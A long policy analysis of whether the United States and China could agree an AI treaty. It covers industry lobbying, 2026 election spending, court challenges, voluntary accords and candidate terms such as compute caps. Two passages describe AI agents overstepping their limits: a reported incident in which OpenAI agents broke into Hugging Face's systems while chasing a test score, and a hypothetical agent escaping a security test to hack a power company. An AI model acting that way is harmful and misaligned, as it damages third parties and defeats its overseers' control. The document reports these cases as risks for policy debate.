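The best reason for American developers to support a treaty is that it would also restrain their Chinese competitors. DuPont had a similar reason to prefer a worldwide rule to an American one. But this reason applies to AI developers only if they are likely to be regulated without a treaty. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, but a company that only has to report and disclose information has little reason to accept a treaty that limits training. The argument would be much stronger if Congress seemed ready to impose a limit on American developers alone.

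Companies might also disagree with each other. Rumsfeld's point about large firms could apply to AI, because a training limit might protect the leading developers from rivals that had not caught up. A developer that was behind, or had just bought the chips for a larger run, would have more reason to oppose the limit. The CFC industry was easier to persuade because one company made a large share of the product and could shift the other companies' position.

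Even if the AI industry united behind a treaty, the United States might not ratify it, because the government has its own interest in stronger models. The American armed forces had little use for chemical weapons by 1997 and no stake in CFCs, but they want capable AI. When the government rejected an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it had secret work to protect and doubted that inspections would catch cheats. Both problems would arise again with a limit on AI training.

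## How do private AI firms complicate approval?

AI companies can influence the people who vote on a treaty, and they can affect how well it works once ratified. They fund candidates, lobby officials, and can challenge an implementing law in court. They own the chips and models that a treaty would limit, and employ most of the people who understand them. They can also sign pledges of their own, which legislators may see as a first step towards a treaty or as a reason not to have one. The companies often disagree, so the industry rarely takes a single position.

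### Election money in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

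NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future. These win rates are poor evidence of influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

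The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Money did not decide the race by itself, since the side that spent more lost. But other legislators will have noticed that writing an AI law can draw an $8 million campaign against them.

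The two networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. AI had become unpopular, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million on the South Carolina Senate race, where the Republican it backed lost a seat her party normally wins easily.

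Individual donors spent far more than either network. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more than $445 million into the election. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. These donors care about much more than AI, so not all of this spending should be counted as AI lobbying.

Recipients do not always do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But blocking a law is easier than passing one, especially in the case of a treaty, because under the two-thirds rule each no vote in the Senate cancels two yes votes. A company that opposes a treaty therefore has to persuade half as many senators as one that supports it.

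### The argument that China will win

The industry's most useful argument against regulation is that it would hand China the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this argument through government speeches and company submissions. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

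Abiri points out that the argument holds only if a lead gained by avoiding regulation lasts, regulation slows companies substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is suggestive, but benchmark scores are a loose measure of who leads, and a country a few points behind on a test could be well behind in what its unreleased models can do.

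The argument is weaker against a treaty than against a domestic law, because a treaty would also bind Chinese developers. Opponents would have to argue that China would cheat, or that the United States would be giving up a race it was winning. Both arguments appeal to people with no stake in an AI company. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

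In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reports. He signed a softer version on 2 June. It asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the order's most important clause to be the one stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing of models.

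CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the order's delay and softer wording as support for the common view that leading technology executives can hold up White House policy or let it through. The timing is consistent with that view, but Trump already believed in the AI race, so these events cannot show that executives changed his mind.

### Some of the firms want to slow down

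By the summer of 2026, part of the industry was asking for restraint. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a later 
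passage in which Pachocki wrote that international coordination on AI development should become a top priority for governments.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

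1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

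OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*. His reply did not commit xAI to anything. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

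Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies that want to slow down may keep going. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers and researchers to the others. A developer can therefore sincerely support a binding rule while racing as fast as it can in the absence of one.

Critics see a commercial motive for this support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow the race. A limit could protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf may be right about the incentive, but the support still has value, since American chemical producers also had commercial reasons to back the treaty that regulated them.

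A more practical problem is that Anthropic supports much weaker terms than some treaty drafters want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft, would postpone AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, potentially for decades. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he proposed that US law include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

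Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

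Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A treaty that barred large training runs until inspectors approved them would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Congress could therefore pass the bill and still need another law to carry out such a treaty.

The interests of other firms differ again. The likely positions in this table are inferences from how each kind of company makes money.

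| Kind of company | What it could gain from a limit on training | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Protection from rivals that are catching up | Growth from its next model |
| Developer that is behind | Time to catch up, if the limit stops the leaders first | Its chance to overtake them |
| Open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to run | Little | Its whole way of releasing models, if the treaty requires control over them after release |
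| Chipmaker | Sales to China, if the agreement loosens export controls | Demand for chips, and some sales to small buyers |

AI companies and their suppliers have conflicting interests, which would make it hard to satisfy them all. Nvidia gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres and has campaigned for years to sell more of its chips in China. A president who offered Beijing looser chip controls in return for a training limit might win Nvidia's support but could lose Anthropic's, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep those controls in place while it negotiates.

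People within the same company also disagree. OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, and employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that he dropped plans to give another $25 million. Senators who ask what OpenAI thinks of a treaty may hear views from its researchers that conflict with the politics its president funds.

### Why ratification would not be enough

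Even if every senator voted for a treaty, AI companies would still hold what it was meant to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and several of the ways involve what developers own or know.

Existing models are the first difficulty, because a company could delete a dangerous model to comply with a treaty and still be unable to prove it. During training, a developer keeps many copies on different machines. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and notes that a developer could secretly extract weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could.

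Publishing the weights would be worse, because no government could recall them from everyone who had downloaded them. An open-weight developer that opposed a treaty could release its best model before the treaty took effect. The release would probably be lawful, and would permanently reduce what the treaty could achieve.

Companies also employ the researchers who find ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a treaty set a limit of 10^27 FLOP, developers could reach the same ability a year later with about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the slow rate, or 1.7 × 10^25 at the fast one. Their research could therefore make the limit useless even if every developer obeyed it.

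Barnett therefore thinks a lasting agreement would need to restrict some research as well as model training. Governments would have to know what researchers were working on, perhaps through regular interviews, but researchers could move to countries outside the agreement.

Governments have some advantages over AI firms. Most AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres, which companies cannot quickly move abroad. Fairly few people can advance the frontier. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in the United States has much to lose by openly defying American law, so quiet evasion is the more likely problem.

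### What could companies win in court?

American companies could also challenge the law implementing a treaty. They would probably rely on free speech and property rights, and on the objections to warrantless searches that critics raised against the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A ban on research would be the part of an agreement most vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence before its author published it. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. An AI researcher who wanted to publish a more efficient training method would have a similar case.

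The government could also cite precedents for restricting speech. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after others printed similar information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. A court might accept a narrow ban on publishing dangerous methods if Congress had explained the danger in detail, but it would be much more sceptical of a ban on general research into making AI more efficient.

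A limit on training should be easier to defend, because running 100,000 chips for three months looks more like operating a factory than speaking. A company would still argue that the resulting model produces speech.

The leading case on disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that pesticide makers gave the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government could owe compensation if it revealed data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it knew then how the data would be treated. Congress could therefore require AI firms to disclose information confidentially to inspectors as a condition of future training runs. Requiring public disclosure is riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts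 law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

AI companies have already begun to make such claims. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak.

Barnett's plan would consolidate large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and the government might have to compensate the companies that own them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. A company that had to surrender its chips might likewise be owed a very large sum, but one that kept ownership and use of them would have a weaker claim than the growers did.

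Even a lawsuit that companies eventually lost could disrupt the agreement, because a judge could suspend part of the law for months while the case went on. The United States might then be in breach of its treaty duties, and China would have to decide whether to keep its own limit in force while it waited for an American court to rule.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Companies made two sets of public promises in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second set was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, described in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

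| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Main promises | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
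| Left out | Penalties, a supervising agency, test standards and any slowdown | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| Absent | Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, whose leaders attended the meeting | United States, China, Google and Meta |

Trump called his AI accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that it creates no legal duty and notes that it does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

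A former negotiator of corporate security agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, criticizes the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The critic writes that a government lawyer would strike out "we believe each company should" because nobody can show that a company has broken it. The criticism is mostly fair. The accord ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, but it has no penalty for companies that fail to.

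According to Nautilus, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the accord also omits the slowdown that three leaders of signatory companies had endorsed weeks earlier. The companies may have dropped the slowdown to reach an agreement with a president who opposed it, or they may never have pressed for it.

The accord says that it may make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Whether it helps or hurts a future treaty depends partly on that sentence. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, which suggests that little more is needed. Senators who want to vote against a treaty can now say that the industry already has controls.

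More hopefully, outside audits could become routine before a treaty reaches the Senate, so companies would have less to fear from inspectors. The EU could easily ratify a convention for a similar reason, because its own AI law already carried it out. But the audits would have to be strict enough to resemble what a treaty required, and the accord does not ensure that. Anthropic, at least, did not treat the accord as a substitute for law, since it was promoting legislation in October and November.

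### Chinese companies and the state

Chinese AI companies cannot finance an opposition candidate or count on a court to overturn a decision by Party leaders. In November 2020, regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. They fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following year. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, although some had planned to order tens of thousands.

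These cases show that Beijing can impose heavy costs on its most valuable companies, but not that it would accept slower AI progress. Abiri cites research by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China used its campaign against internet platforms to push them towards core technologies, including AI. A training limit, by contrast, would require the government to give up some of the technological progress it wanted from that campaign.

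Chinese AI companies still have influence, partly because officials depend on them for technical advice. Xi Jinping met leading technology founders in February 2025, including Alibaba's Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Companies short of advanced chips would have good reason to welcome an agreement that gave them more. But many of the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a rule requiring control over released models would hurt them more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

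American companies' proposals can also provoke opposition in Beijing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Party newspaper, attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The plan combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, so Chinese officials could easily read it that way. An American president may therefore find it easier to win support in Washington for a text the leading developers helped write, but harder to persuade Beijing to accept it.

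### Do the companies have a veto?

AI companies do not have a veto, since governments have several times imposed serious burdens on them without their agreement. For example, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department issued an export order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The Pentagon also overrode Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused these restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another made under a different law. Fudan University reports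 that a presidential memorandum in June also limited how far suppliers can alter or interrupt AI services in national security work without the government's approval.

Companies have lost in legislatures as well. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, a position that suited European developers, including the French company Mistral. The final AI Act regulated those models anyway, though it exempted most open ones from some duties.

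The evidence from other cases is mixed. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the decision, and by July the administration had said it would grant the licences.

So the companies have no general veto, but most of these defeats differ from what a treaty would require. In the American cases, the executive acted alone, under powers it already claimed, and usually against one company. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI, so its victory over Anthropic is weak evidence of whether it would support a limit on training. The EU case is closer to a treaty, because legislators imposed rules on an entire industry. But those rules mostly require documentation, testing and risk management, and they don't require any developer to stop training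 at a fixed size.

In the Senate, the companies' power to block an agreement depends on the voting rule, which differs for treaties and bills. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate support the agreement, opponents need 34 of the 44 Republicans (77%) to defeat it as a treaty, but 41 (93%) to filibuster it as a bill. A united industry might fairly often persuade 34 Republicans. Persuading 41 would be difficult if even one leading developer was telling Republicans that it wanted the law.

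### Could companies do better than governments?

Some people in the industry argue that private rules can spread faster than treaties. A company can apply one safety standard in every country where it operates without waiting for legislatures. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while governments work on laws, because legislation is slow and AI moves quickly. He also describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers until its competitors copy it. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, is a small example.

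Nuclear power offers a stronger precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster, the companies and state bodies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members include operators from both sides of the Cold War and from China, and teams from one country review the safety of plants in another. No parliament had to ratify the arrangement. AI developers could set up a similar body for security and incident reports, and Chinese companies might be able to join, since one, Zhipu, signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments.

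Nuclear operators had less reason to fear each other than AI developers do. A reactor in Ukraine does not take customers from one in Ohio, and an accident at either hurts the whole industry. National regulators can also close a plant whose owner ignores advice. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that skips a costly precaution may gain an advantage over the others.

Companies can also drop their promises without anyone else's consent. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A joint slowdown by American companies would probably need the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants. A Chinese company would also need its own government's permission, and it could not promise that the army would observe the same limit.

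## On which terms could the United States and China both agree?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on what its companies may train.

### What the three summits produced

None of the meetings produced a signed agreement on AI. After the Beijing summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

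In September each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the same two promises in nearly the same words, in a passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

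The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The disagreement is trivial for a dialogue but would matter in a treaty, which has to define what it restricts. If "super intelligence" means all AI, drafters who want to ban only systems far more capable than people will need another term for those systems.

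The Shenzhen summit added little in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but presents this as Xi's own view, not as something Trump accepted. The leaders also issued a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

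Officials claimed agreements that the documents do not contain. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September visit that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), but China's own list does not include this promise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor the declaration with Russia mentions this agreement.

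Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (張, 2026). International law allows oral agreements, but an agreement with undefined terms gives neither government anything to comply with.

### An incident channel

The channel is the mildest term under discussion, and both governments have accepted it in principle. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" before the September summit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

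If an AI agent escaped from an American company's security test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, provided they believed it. But the caller would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal what the agent can do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

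A hotline also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that how useful an AI hotline was would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

The two countries have had trouble staffing talks before. Asia Society blamed generalists on both sides for the collapse of the talks that began in Geneva in 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, instead describes a mismatch between American technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers an explanation that fits Brookings' account better. China seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady the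 whole relationship, whereas the Americans treated them as a way to manage particular risks. A channel designed to steady the relationship could produce regular meetings and still be no help in an emergency.

Neither country needs its legislature's approval to set up the channel. The American president can do it as a political commitment, and a Chinese ministry could probably conclude the agreement and file the text. Few people in either country have a reason to oppose it, although intelligence agencies will want a say in what officials disclose.

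### Human control of weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In mid-2026 Asia Society still called the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

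The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. American policy already required a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and members of Congress would have struggled to justify opposing the promise.

Bessent's wider version, covering all major military operations, would be harder to turn into a rule, because a commander who approves a mission for a thousand drones has been "involved" even if software picks every target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for weapons that select targets themselves. China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition is very narrow, covering only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off.

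Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, since a drone with a human supervisor looks the same as one without, so the armed forces on both sides might accept a vague promise but resist a precise one. A political commitment would need no vote in Congress, but the 1961 arms control statute requires a treaty or legislation for a binding agreement that significantly limits American forces or weapons.

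Rules on military decisions would also not restrict frontier training. A developer could build a far more capable model even if humans kept control of every missile.

### Sharing test results

A stricter agreement would require each country to test its most capable models before release and share what it learned. The two governments worry about many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

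Access to each other's models is much less equal. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American officials can test the models without permission, as the Commerce Department did with DeepSeek's in 2025. Chinese officials can't do the same with closed American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Mutual access would therefore give China much more new information than it would give the United States. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the issues the dialogue still has to settle.

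American developers also fear distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An evaluator with generous access would be well placed to do this. Trump rejected the whole idea after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

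A more realistic version would leave each government to test its own companies' models. The two governments would agree on a list of dangers, then tell each other when a model crossed a defined threshold, such as being able to help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. They would not need to exchange the test questions, which can be dangerous when they concern biological weapons. But each side would have to trust the other's evaluators, who would have a strong incentive to protect their own country's leading companies.

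An American president could share existing test results without new legislation, unless they contained a company's trade secrets or were subject to export controls. Making every developer submit to tests would require an act of Congress. In China, the State Council could probably approve a joint programme, though the security ministries might object to telling the United States how well a Chinese model could hack.

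### Reporting large training runs

A reporting rule would require developers to tell their own government about every training run above a threshold, such as the 10^26 FLOP that several American states use. The two governments would then exchange the figures. China's rules on generative AI mostly apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer could train a model for internal use without triggering them.

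The figures would reveal much about each country's chips. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. A Chinese company that reported such a run might be admitting that it had smuggled chips, or showing American officials how well China's own chips worked. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington would use the figures to tighten its export controls.

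American developers would object to a reporting rule for a different reason, because they would reach the threshold more often and so reveal more of their plans. But the rule would not stop them from training, so reporting is the strictest term that a large part of the American industry might accept. It would also supply information that any later limit would need.

Mandatory testing has some support in the Senate. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine those that released one without complying at least $1 million a day. The bill has no provision for giving the results to China, and many senators who support the domestic rule would probably oppose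 adding one.

### How low should a cap on training be?

A cap would go further and forbid training runs above a certain size. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants a limit a thousand times lower.

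MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with a US-China executive council at the top. Owners of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to accept monitoring. The parties would prohibit research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems considered safe. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

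The next table uses the same assumption about the H100 to show how large an operation each threshold would cover.

| Training compute | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run | Use in rules and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | Monitoring begins in MIRI's draft |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | Ban begins in MIRI's draft |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Duties begin in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and several state laws |
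| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | Ban begins in Aguirre's proposal |

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, which a university or a small company could afford. The 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft would therefore cover a very large number of organisations. A cap of 10^27 would restrain only the few that could assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, so it would face far fewer opponents and require inspections at far fewer sites.

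MIRI has a good technical reason for starting with such a low limit. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. At the rates cited by Barnett, who helped draft the agreement, a limit a thousand times lower would lose its advantage in just over six years if progress were slow, or in about 20 months if it were fast. If unrestrained training really does threaten everyone's survival, a cap that developers can get around within a year or two offers little protection. The research ban is meant to slow these efficiency gains.

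The two caps would also affect the countries differently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion units of text, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each unit. The standard estimate of training compute multiplies these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would stop China from training even that model again. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let Chinese developers multiply their training compute by 300, but the leading American companies would soon reach it. One of them had already used nearly half that amount by early 2025.

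China should therefore find the higher cap attractive, and American opponents would say it gave away the American lead. A lower cap treats the two countries more equally, but only because both would give up so much. There may be no cap that both governments consider fair, so one side would probably have to compensate the other.

The obvious way to compensate China would be to loosen American export controls on chips, which Xi criticised in his opening remarks at the Lima meeting in 2024, according to KIOS. But offering to loosen them could lose more votes in Congress than the agreement gained. In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from approving sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

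The administration has also further restricted China's access to chips, under a rule that took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If China is losing interest in the chips that the United States will sell, offering to loosen controls on them is less useful in bargaining.

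### A halt to superintelligence

A cap limits how developers train AI, whereas a halt would forbid them from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

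The list includes supporters of a halt from China and from both sides of American party politics, but none of the four could commit a government. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is as compatible with a race to build a superintelligence that the Chinese government believes it can control as it is with a halt.

No one can say in advance exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, so a halt to developing it would also need a measurable limit. Drafters would soon be arguing over compute thresholds again, and they would have to restrict research too. In the United States, a research ban would be especially vulnerable in court. The armed forces and nearly all frontier developers, including some that favour slowing down, would have reasons to oppose a halt.

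### The terms compared

In this table, † marks an inference from the interests of the people affected or from each country's approval rules. The other entries are based on public statements, laws or published agreements.

| Term | American position | Chinese position | Likely opponents at home | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Few† | None in Congress; a Chinese ministry files the text† |
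| Human control of nuclear launch | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | Few† | None for a political commitment |
| Human involvement in other major military action | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi supports human control of AI in general | Armed forces, if the rule is precise† | None for a political commitment; Congress for binding limits on forces |
| Shared testing before release | Trump doesn't want to "open it up" | Open to an exchange of methods† | American developers; security agencies in both countries† | None to share existing results; a US law to compel tests; State Council† |
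| Reporting above 10^26 FLOP | State rules but no federal one | Wary of revealing its chips† | Security agencies; firms with smuggled chips† | A US law, most safely†; State Council or Standing Committee† |
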